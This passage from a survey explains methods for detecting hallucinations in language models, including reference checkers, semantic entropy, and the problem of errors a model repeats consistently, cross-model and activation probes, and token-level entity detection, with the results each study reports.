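### Searching databases

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that letting models look references up raised both their recall and their false positive rates. They allowed GPT-5.1 up to five searches per reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly works, and in the preprint archive arXiv. Its recall rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could call a rule-based reference checker, went from 78.1% to 99.0% recall, and its false positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%.

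The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. But each database covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested this explanation by replacing the model with a simple program that searched the same three sources for each title and applied different rules to the results. Flagging every reference missing from at least one source gave a recall of 83.5% and a false positive rate of 72.9%. Flagging only references missing from all three reduced the false positive rate to 4.9%, but recall fell to 25.1%.

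Recall fell so far because many hallucinated references describe a real paper incorrectly, and a search for the title still finds that paper. A good checker therefore needs to flag a reference if no source has it or if a source has it with different details.

A failed search can cause the same mistake as a missing record. If a database blocks the request or is overloaded, a careless checker concludes that the paper does not exist. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) initially reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. A second audit, which did not treat failed lookups as evidence that a paper did not exist, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers. Of the 939 citations that the first audit had called phantoms, 652 led to the cited work, 208 matched no reference in the original bibliographies,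 and none was fabricated. As with Churilov's package names, much of the original count came from errors in extraction and lookup.

In İlter's second audit, nine of the 13 fabricated references were "chimeric". An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine, and someone had to read the entries to find the other seven.

### Papers newer than the training data

A model that works from memory cannot easily tell an invented paper from a real one published after its training data ends, because it has seen neither. To test this, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger added 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. The false positive rate of GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, rose from 41.1% on the older papers to 75.9% on the newer ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 5.0% to 25.0%. In a separate test on biomedical papers from 2026, the models gave the date as a reason in 89%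 of their false alarms, with explanations such as "2026 is in the future".

More recent training data helps. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, wrongly flagged 28% of the added papers from 2024, compared with 56% for GPT-5.1. But 28% is still high for papers published well before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so the cutoff does not explain all of the wrong flags.

Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception, with a false positive rate of about 7% on both older and newer papers. It might have memorized the newer ones, so Kim, Brendel and Reizinger gave it 150 titles and asked for the authors. It could name them for only 29% of the papers, but it accepted 84% of the rest as real. This suggests that it is less likely to treat an unfamiliar paper as fake, though a model may have been trained on a paper without being able to list its authors.

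Reminding a model that its knowledge has an end date is not a general solution. With such a reminder, GPT-5.1 no longer wrongly flagged any newer papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the newer entries. It gave the same answer for 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the newer entries and 9% of the older ones. Database searches do not fully solve the problem either, because some databases take weeks or months to add new preprints.

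### Rules first, a model second

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger obtained their best results with a two-stage system. The first stage is bibtex-updater, a rule-based program written by Reizinger. It rejects references with impossible dates or identifiers that do not resolve, then searches several databases for the title and first author. It picks the closest match, giving the title a weight of 70% and the authors 30%, and compares the remaining fields. It then reports a verdict such as "verified", "swapped authors", "venue mismatch" or "not found", which identifies the type of any error. If the evidence is unclear, the reference goes to the second stage, a model that can search for more.

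On the main test set, the program classified 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet classified 151 of them as hallucinated and 2 as real, and left 84 undecided. When the undecided references were counted as hallucinated, the program and Sonnet together had a recall of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. On a second test set, recall was again 99.0% and the false positive rate was 5.8%.

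The model appears to have contributed very little here, since it cleared only two of the 237 references. A rule that flagged everything the program could not decide would have scored almost the same. With GPT-5.1 as the second stage, it cleared 11 references and recall fell to 97.4%.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat the result as an upper bound because they developed the program and the benchmark together, and the benchmark's checks partly mirror the program's steps. The choice of real entries also favours the program. The benchmark includes only real papers that databases confirmed, so a reference that the program cannot confirm is very likely to be hallucinated. In an actual submission, such a reference might be a real but obscure paper.

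Tests on other material give a more realistic picture. On 152 real biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, the program could not decide 71% of the time. The model then cleared most of the undecided papers, but the two stages together still wrongly flagged 18.9%.

Another test used 341 references that ChatGPT wrote for literature reviews in 42 subjects and that human researchers checked. The program alone caught all 139 invented works, with a false positive rate of 7.6% over the whole set. But it caught only 3 of the 12 real works with wrong authors, compared with 98.5% of the swapped authors in the main test set. Twelve cases are a small sample, but the gap suggests that the program's success at catching wrong authors depends on how the benchmark swaps them.

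The ChatGPT references also show that the mix of types can change as models improve. The original researchers found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 only 18%. GPT-4's errors were more often wrong details of real papers, and every checker caught a smaller share of its errors than of GPT-3.5's. The program's recall fell from 99% on GPT-3.5's references to 84% on GPT-4's.

### Real works cited wrongly

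The definition of a hallucination also affects which checker comes first. Four of HALLMARK's hallucination types are errors in citing a real work that a reader could still find: the wrong venue, a preprint presented as a conference paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These types make up 139 of the 519 hallucinated entries in the second test set.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger scored 20 checkers on this set under three definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms. A perfect checker scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

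| Checker | All 14 types are hallucinations | The four types are left out | Flagging the four types is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Rule-based program alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

The two-stage arrangement leads under the first two definitions but falls behind the program under the third, because it flags 99% of the real works cited wrongly, while the program flags 60%. Of the 20 checkers, 16 change rank between the first and third definitions.

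The right definition depends on the purpose. A copy editor wants to find every wrong detail, but a conference that rejects papers for invented references needs to avoid accusing authors who only got a venue wrong. Conferences also differ in what they count as hallucinated. ICML 2026 tells its area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, to call a reference hallucinated only if no document with a similar title exists, so a real paper with swapped authors does not count. ICLR 2026 also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them.

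## Resampling a model, and why repeated errors escape

A registry can show that a package does not exist, and a library catalogue can do the same for a reference. For most other statements, such as which sport an athlete plays, there is no convenient list of true answers to check against. Resampling avoids the need for one by asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning.

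Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed resampling for models whose probabilities and activations users cannot see. In their example, a model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a" because its training data mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so repeated samples will name different ones.

SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then to generate 20 more versions of each. ChatGPT then judged whether each version supported each sentence in the original passage. A sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly wrong. On a scale that combines precision and recall, where guessing would score 73 out of 100, the method scored 93. The best score based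 on GPT-3's own token probabilities was 88.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so one paragraph from an outside source was a better check than 20 more samples from the same model.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Counting different answers is hard because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning before they measure the spread. They sample ten answers to a question and have a language model judge whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other.

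Semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups. This is the version for users who see only the text. Where token probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If ten answers fall into groups of four, three and three, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats. The table compares this with two other cases.

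| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Flag at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Three meanings, split 4/3/3 | 1.09 | Yes |
| Two meanings, split 9/1 | 0.33 | No |
| One meaning, all ten wrong | 0 | No |

The last row would look the same if all ten answers were right. Lowering the threshold does not help, because zero is the lowest possible score and a threshold that flagged it would flag every answer. A correct answer with one stray sample scores 0.33, so it looks more suspicious than an error the model repeats in all ten samples.

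Semantic entropy still works fairly well on average. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and got an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. Their tests counted every wrong answer as an error to catch, including consistent mistakes learned from the training data, which they say the method is not suited to detect. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it finds unstable errors.

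The grouping step can also cause false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. All were correct, but a year alone does not entail a specific day, so the answers formed two groups and the method flagged them.

### How detectors do on repeated errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* measures how much worse detectors do on repeated errors, using the strict rule described earlier that all 16 answers must mean the same thing. For each model, the researchers built two test sets that had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The errors in one set were all repeated, and those in the other were all unstable. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on SciQ science questions.

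| Detector | Repeated errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The probe, a small classifier trained on activations, was trained using questions from the same dataset. The pattern was similar for the other three models and for trivia questions. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on unstable ones.

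The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from how the researchers chose the repeated errors. They chose errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors had to be close to zero. They did not select correct answers this way, and some of those vary and can have higher entropy than the errors, which can push the AUC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not compare samples. The probe uses only the model's activations for a single answer, and its AUC is still 0.13 lower on repeated errors.

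This problem persists in larger models. The same study counted errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector based on disagreement would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors, since a greater proportion of them are repeated. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

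### Adding a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* therefore adds a probe on a second model. This second model does not write an answer of its own. It reads the question together with the generator's answer, and a separate probe scores the activations that result. The final score is a weighted average:

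score = (1 − λ) × (score from the generator's probe) + λ × (score from the second model's probe).

The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best on validation data. With Qwen2.5 14B as the second model, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B on repeated errors in SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. Using the second model takes little compute compared with drawing 10 to 20 extra answers, because it processes the text only once.

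The second model may help mainly because it has more factual knowledge. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the generator's own probe had an AUC of 0.825 on repeated errors in SciQ. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. When Qwen2.5 72B was the second model, the best λ was 1, which gave the generator's activations no weight. Smaller second models helped less, with combined AUCs of 0.845 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.836 for Qwen2.5 3B. The study concludes that a larger model from a different family works best, but this comparison covers only four second models, one generator and one dataset.

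The 9.6% figure may partly reflect Llama 3.1 70B's greater accuracy, since it is five times as large as Qwen2.5 14B and answers more of the questions correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports substantial agreement between models when both are wrong. The low figure is compatible with that finding, because a second model can correct most of the first one's errors and still give the same wrong answer in many of the remaining cases. A second model is least useful for errors that many models share, such as the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

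### How much of the gap is circular

Darshan and colleagues encountered the circularity described above and tried to remove it. They sorted the errors by whether most of the three samples agreed, then scored every question by how much its answers disagreed. On three sets of factual questions and four models, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for unstable ones, a gap of 0.35 to 0.46. But the measure used to sort the errors was nearly equivalent to the one used to detect them, with correlations between −0.94 and −1.00, so the researchers treat the gap as a description and not as evidence.

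For their main test, they kept the labels fixed and changed the detector. One new score measured how many content words the full responses shared, and another used a separate language model to compare their meanings. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 for the first score and between 0.08 and 0.26 for the second, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. These scores are not fully independent of the labels, because if three responses all name baseball, their full texts will tend to be similar too.

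Two further tests separate labels and scores more strictly. In the first, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 samples from one model, LLaDA 8B, for each of 150 questions. They used nine samples to label the error and the other nine to score it. The gap was clear on the datasets TriviaQA (about 0.3) and HotpotQA (about 0.1). On PopQA it was only 0.07 for shared words and 0.02 for meaning, so it may not be real there.

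The second test does not compare samples. LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out text and fill in words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A detector can therefore measure when each word of the answer settles, and how confidently, within a single run. The AUC for repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than unstable ones. For LLaDA, their AUC was 0.09 to 0.12 lower, while for Dream the difference was statistically clear on only one of the three datasets. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect even when the method does not measure agreement, but the true gap is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.4.

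The number of errors of the harder kind depends on the model and on the test for whether two answers match. Darshan and colleagues first counted answers as the same if they shared enough words, then repeated the analysis with mutual entailment. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Model | Repeated errors, by shared words | Repeated errors, by mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
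| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

Dream has the lowest share by either rule, but the order of the other models is less stable. On PopQA, LLaDA has the highest share under the shared-words rule but a lower share than Llama and Qwen under the mutual-entailment rule. Three samples is also a small number, and about 21% of LLaDA's errors changed category when Darshan and colleagues relabelled them with all 18.

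Some of the repeated "hallucinations" are not confident errors. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama 3.1 8B replied in all three samples that several cathedrals have that name and that it could not determine the answer. Under the definition that Kim and colleagues favour, this would not be a hallucination. Such replies were rare for LLaDA and Dream, where repeated refusals dominated on at most 2.2% of the questions that both models got wrong.

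### Rephrasing the question

Resampling changes only the random choices a model makes, but the question can be changed too. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if any of these attempts corrects it and a "confabulation" if none does. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30.

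With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions that the models got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and on the remaining 2% the models expressed doubt. When one of the instructions added that the model could say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of doubt rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. A single admission of doubt was enough to move a question out of the confabulation group, so the models did not necessarily admit ignorance most of the time. The shift suggests that many errors that survive rephrasing are less fixed than they appear, and that giving a model explicit permission to decline is worthwhile.

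The few errors that a model still asserted without any sign of doubt were the hardest to catch. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50% of these confabulations on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, though the detectors varied widely. The same methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

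This test sorts known errors but does not find new ones, because someone must already have the right answer. Asking ten paraphrases and taking the most common answer may not reveal it, since in the typical semantic illusion only about 17% of paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer and 13% led Llama to it. That is four or five out of 30, so the right answer may be hard to distinguish from a stray one. Each additional attempt also gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so Kim and colleagues describe their count of confabulations as an upper bound on what the model cannot retrieve.

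### Training a model to vary its answers

If repeated errors escape because the samples agree, one could train the model to vary its answers more. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama 3 8B to questions from the SQuAD dataset and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten. This is far below the shares of repeated errors in the table above, but requiring ten identical answers is much stricter than requiring two matching answers out of three.

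Li, Dai and Li tried two kinds of further training. In the first, they trained the model on several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question instead of one. In the second, they trained it to prefer a list of varied paraphrases over a list of near-copies. Neither method teaches the model to give different facts. They report that the extra variety mostly affects the wording when the model is right, but when it is wrong, its answers also spread over more meanings, which raises semantic entropy.

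For Llama 3 8B, the second kind of training raised the AUC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.816 on TriviaQA, from 0.705 to 0.759 on SQuAD, and from 0.676 to 0.746 on NQ-Open, a set of real questions to Google. It did not reduce the model's accuracy, while the first kind reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%. Gains without a loss of accuracy are more convincing, because a detector can look better when the model makes new mistakes that are easy to spot.

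Variety accounts for only part of the improvement. Ordinary training with one answer per question raised the AUC on NQ-Open to 0.745, about the same as training with varied answers. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, ordinary training helped Llama much less, so variety seems to matter there.

Li and colleagues also measured the share of hallucinations that went unflagged when the threshold was set to falsely flag 20% of correct answers. On NQ-Open, the share was 33.7% before the first kind of training and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD, the same training lowered it from 30.3% to 22.4%. The NQ-Open figures are hard to reconcile with the AUCs, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. A detector that catches 81% of hallucinations at a 20% false positive rate would normally have an AUC of at least 0.8, but the highest in the study on this dataset was 0.752.

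This approach is also available only to people who can retrain the model. Customers of a closed commercial model can make its sampling more random, but this worked less well than retraining in the same study.

### Combining many signals

Another response is to feed agreement into a classifier along with other signs of error. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran Mistral 7B about 30 times per question and computed 31 features. Besides semantic entropy, these include whether the direct answer matches the one the model gives after reasoning step by step, whether the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased, and how close the runner-up tokens came to being chosen. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to weigh these features.

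On questions pooled from seven datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone, but within single datasets its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The pooled figure is higher because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. Mistral got 27% of the questions wrong in the easiest dataset and 85% in the hardest. Based on the published counts, a program that knew only which dataset a question came from, and scored it by that dataset's error rate, would reach an AUC of about 0.78. Bera and colleagues rescaled the features separately for each dataset, which makes the datasets harder, but not impossible, to recognise. The size of the test is also uncertain, because they report a total of 7,617 questions but the counts for the seven datasets add up to 6,017.

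The results for single datasets are therefore the better guide. The classifier did worst on yes-or-no questions (0.54), where there are only two answers to disagree about, and on SQuAD 2.0 (0.56), which includes questions that have no answer. Bera and colleagues attribute the second result to Mistral consistently making up answers instead of declining, so that none of the signals showed any uncertainty. Combining features did not solve the problem of repeated errors in this case. A smaller version with five runs and four features had a pooled AUC of 0.78, close to the full system's.

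*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* does without resampling and disturbs the model itself. It starts from the idea that a model has learned a true fact from many contexts, so many of its weights support the answer, while a memorised error rests on fewer and is more fragile. The method isolates the name in the model's answer and computes the gradient, which describes how the weights in the last layer would have to change to make that name more probable. It then adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. The score is

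S = ‖g₁‖ × (1 − cos(g₁, g₂)),

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients before and after the noise, ‖g₁‖ is the size of the first, and the cosine measures how similar their directions are. A small disturbance that turns the gradient sharply produces a high score, even if the model would have given the same answer every time.

The study reports that this score beats methods based on entropy, and that a direct measure of fragility was on average 2.5 times as high for repeated errors as for facts. The theoretical support is weaker, because the derivation assumes that the first gradient is zero, which would make the score zero as well. The case for the formula therefore rests on the experiments. Computing the score also requires full access to the model's weights.

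### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In long answers, samples can also agree because one false claim follows from another. If a model writing a biography invents a university for its subject, the next sentences may describe her professors there, and they can be quite predictable because the university is already in the text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims directly after it, in long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for the later claims, and there were almost four times as many of them (10,900 against 2,858).

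Token probabilities suggest why repeated errors escape detection. When the model first invents something, its uncertainty about the next token rises sharply, but halves within one token. Its disagreement with a larger model takes three to five tokens to halve. A detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty is therefore most likely to catch a chain of errors at its start. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty also falls for true claims later in an answer. If it does, a threshold that changes with position might help.

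The chains become more common in larger models relative to their overall error rate. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. A person checking a long answer could therefore start with the first flagged claim and then doubt the sentences that build on it, even if their scores are low.

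### What agreement says about recurrence and about truth

Resampling measures how often an error recurs, with a precision that depends on the number of samples. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it ten times out of ten is p¹⁰. For p = 0.74 this is about 5%, so ten matching answers are good evidence that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time. Three matching answers are much weaker evidence, since an answer the model gives only half the time will appear three times in a row 12.5% of the time.

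The estimate applies only to the settings used. Lower temperatures make a model choose the most probable tokens more often, so more of its errors repeat. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, Li, Dai and Li at 0.8, and *Too Consistent to Detect* at 0.5. An error that looks stable at 0.5 may vary at 1, which is another reason the shares of repeated errors in these studies are not directly comparable.

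Agreement under one wording also does not guarantee agreement under another. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different formats, for instance with the options reordered. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia 12B and Bloom 7.1B hardly changed between formats, but each model changed its answer to at least half of the questions. Some of the models' correct answers were therefore correct only in certain formats, and Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi would treat these as cautiously as wrong answers that change.

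They compared detectors and concluded that existing methods mostly detect consistency, not correctness. How well consistency indicates correctness depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-NeoX 20B gave the same answer in every format to 77% of the questions, but its average accuracy was only 20%. At least 74% of its stable answers were therefore wrong, a minimum that assumes every correct answer was stable. Llama 2 13B gave stable answers to 78% of the questions and had an accuracy of 33%, so at least 58% of its stable answers were wrong.

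## Classifiers trained on a model's activations

A probe can score a single answer without sampling more, because it uses the model's activations and not just the text, which is all that resampling uses. This helps with repeated errors, on which the probe did best of the four detectors in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

In Llama 2 7B, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes such a list, h, and computes

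p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b to get a total z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns z into a value p between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. For example, a total of −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88.

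To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts whose errors they know and save the activations. An algorithm then adjusts w and b until hallucinated tokens tend to get a high p and other tokens a low one. The model does not change. Applying the trained probe takes far less compute than generating the token.

### True and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early classifier of this kind, SAPLMA, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model's activations must reflect whether a sentence is true, because its truth affects what text follows. A text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to then call this a past misconception, while one that contains "The Earth orbits the sun" may turn to the other planets. A model can still write a false sentence because it commits to one token at a time and can reach a point, such as "Pluto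 is the smallest", where few true endings remain.

Azaria and Mitchell made 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. A true statement might give hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and the false version might use a number from another row, such as 34. They ran the statements through two models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a small neural network, more flexible than the linear formula above, to separate true statements from false ones using the activations at the last word. They always tested it on a topic they had left out of its training.

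At the best layer, the classifiers' average accuracy was 71% with OPT's activations and 83% with Llama 2's, compared with 50% for guessing. With Llama 2's activations, accuracy ranged from 69% on statements about chemical elements to 92% on statements about cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the statements provided little information about whether they were true.

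SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written, with an accuracy of at most 64% and an AUC of at most 0.76. The best layer also changed, from the 20th of 32 to the 28th. Accuracy rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell chose a new threshold using some of these sentences, but GPT-4 reached 84% from the text alone. Results on ready-made true and false statements can therefore overstate how well a probe will work on a model's own writing.

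### Why token probabilities flag too much

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, so a probe is worth training only if it outperforms them. But probabilities can mislead. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", because extra words and rare words lower a sentence's probability. Their probe, SAPLMA, estimated a 3% chance that the false sentence was true and a 90% chance that the true one was.

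Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested probabilities on smaller pieces of text in *HalluEntity*. They split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, which they call entities, although many are ordinary words. A single sentence can contain both correct and hallucinated units. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is correct but the town is wrong. About 15% of the units were hallucinated. They then used seventeen open models to compute the probability of each token in the biographies.

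The table gives results for Llama 3 8B at the threshold that best balances precision and recall. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the base rate.

| Score | Precision | Recall | Share of all units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token | 18% | 74% | about 62% |
| Entropy over possible next tokens | 17% | 86% | about 76% |
| Focus | 38% | 66% | about 26% |

Flagging units at random would give a precision of 15%, and the two simple scores do barely better. They catch most hallucinations only because they flag most of the text.

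A correct name can have a low probability because many other names would also have been correct. A biography of an actor could mention any of a dozen films next, so each gets only a small share of the probability. The models were also least confident about the first words of a sentence, though only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Token probability therefore produced more false alarms early in a sentence and missed more errors late in it.

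The Focus method scores only names and other key words, and raises the score of words that depend on suspicious earlier ones. It outperformed the other methods with all 17 models, but most of its flags were still false alarms, including accurate details such as the film title "A Bronx Tale". Using a larger model usually made little difference. The models were scoring text written by ChatGPT, so probabilities from the model that wrote the text might work somewhat better. Yeh and colleagues conclude that probabilities are unreliable for detecting hallucinations and suggest also using the model's internal states.

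### Labelling long answers token by token

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a model's activations to flag invented names, dates and citations in answers of several paragraphs while the model was still writing them.

Obeso and colleagues first needed answers with many checkable details, so they took 2,280 prompts from an existing collection, LongFact, and made about ten times as many new ones. Most of the new prompts are about narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Others are requests for biographies, the facts of landmark American court cases, or research summaries with references. Each prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible. They avoided obscure court cases because the models often declined to answer, which left nothing to label.

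Claude Sonnet 4 then annotated the answers using web search. It copied each name, date, number or citation, looked for evidence, and labelled the item "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinated. They discarded any item that did not match the answer word for word, which removed passages the annotator had invented.

They chose such items over whole claims because an item has exact boundaries in the text. Methods that check claims usually rewrite the answer as a list of short statements, so it is no longer clear which tokens each statement came from. However, marking individual items can miss a false connection between two real things. One answer blamed Senator Henry Jackson's opposition for the US Senate's failure to ratify an agreement. The senator is real, so any error lies in the whole claim. The annotator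 sometimes marked longer passages to capture such errors.

Every token inside an item receives the item's label, and every token outside one counts as correct. This causes a problem in a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. A probe trained simply to match the labels would have to give "born" and "in" high scores too. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

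loss = (1 − ω) × (penalty for every token) + ω × (penalty for the highest-scoring token in each item).

For a score p, the penalty is −ln p if the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "supported". Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the date is invented. The token penalties are 2.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 0.1, so nearly all of the loss comes from tokens that contain no error. The item penalty depends only on "02", which has the highest score, and is 0.1. If the date were correct, the same scores would give an item penalty of 2.3, so every token in a correct item needs a low score to keep the penalty small.

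The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token early on and can later concentrate on the most informative one. In the first penalty, tokens inside items count ten times as much as other tokens, which are far more numerous and would otherwise dominate.

The linear probe applies the formula given earlier at a layer 95% of the way through the model. A second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of trainable weights, to the layers before the probe. Training the adapters changes the activations so that the probe can detect hallucinations more easily.

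### How much the probes catch

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. For each, Obeso and colleagues trained classifiers on about 25,000 answers from five models. Each test item received the score of its highest-scoring token. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers and on short trivia questions, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

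| Detector | Long answers: AUC | Long answers: recall | Trivia: AUC | Trivia: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes did much better than the other detectors on long answers. But even the best probe missed more than a quarter of the hallucinated items while wrongly flagging a tenth of the correct ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for practical use.

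Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage on long answers because it was designed for questions with one answer. To adapt it, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each item, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much they differed in meaning. Continuations can differ because they mention different true details, and this raises the scores of correct items.

The trivia results probably make detection look easier than it is, because Obeso and colleagues asked each question five times and dropped those the model got right only some of the time. The wrong answers to a remaining question could still vary from run to run, so they are not all repeated errors.

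Asking the models about their own text worked much less well than reading their activations. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's answer and asked the model whether that sentence contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

The adapters can make the model worse. With unrestricted adapters, GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons, and Llama's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 71% to 63%. Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the model's token probabilities. With a suitable setting, GPT-4.1 preferred the new answers in 53% of comparisons and MMLU accuracy returned to 71%. The AUC on long answers fell only from 0.894 to 0.890, so the adapters can provide most of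 their benefit without noticeably changing the model's behaviour.

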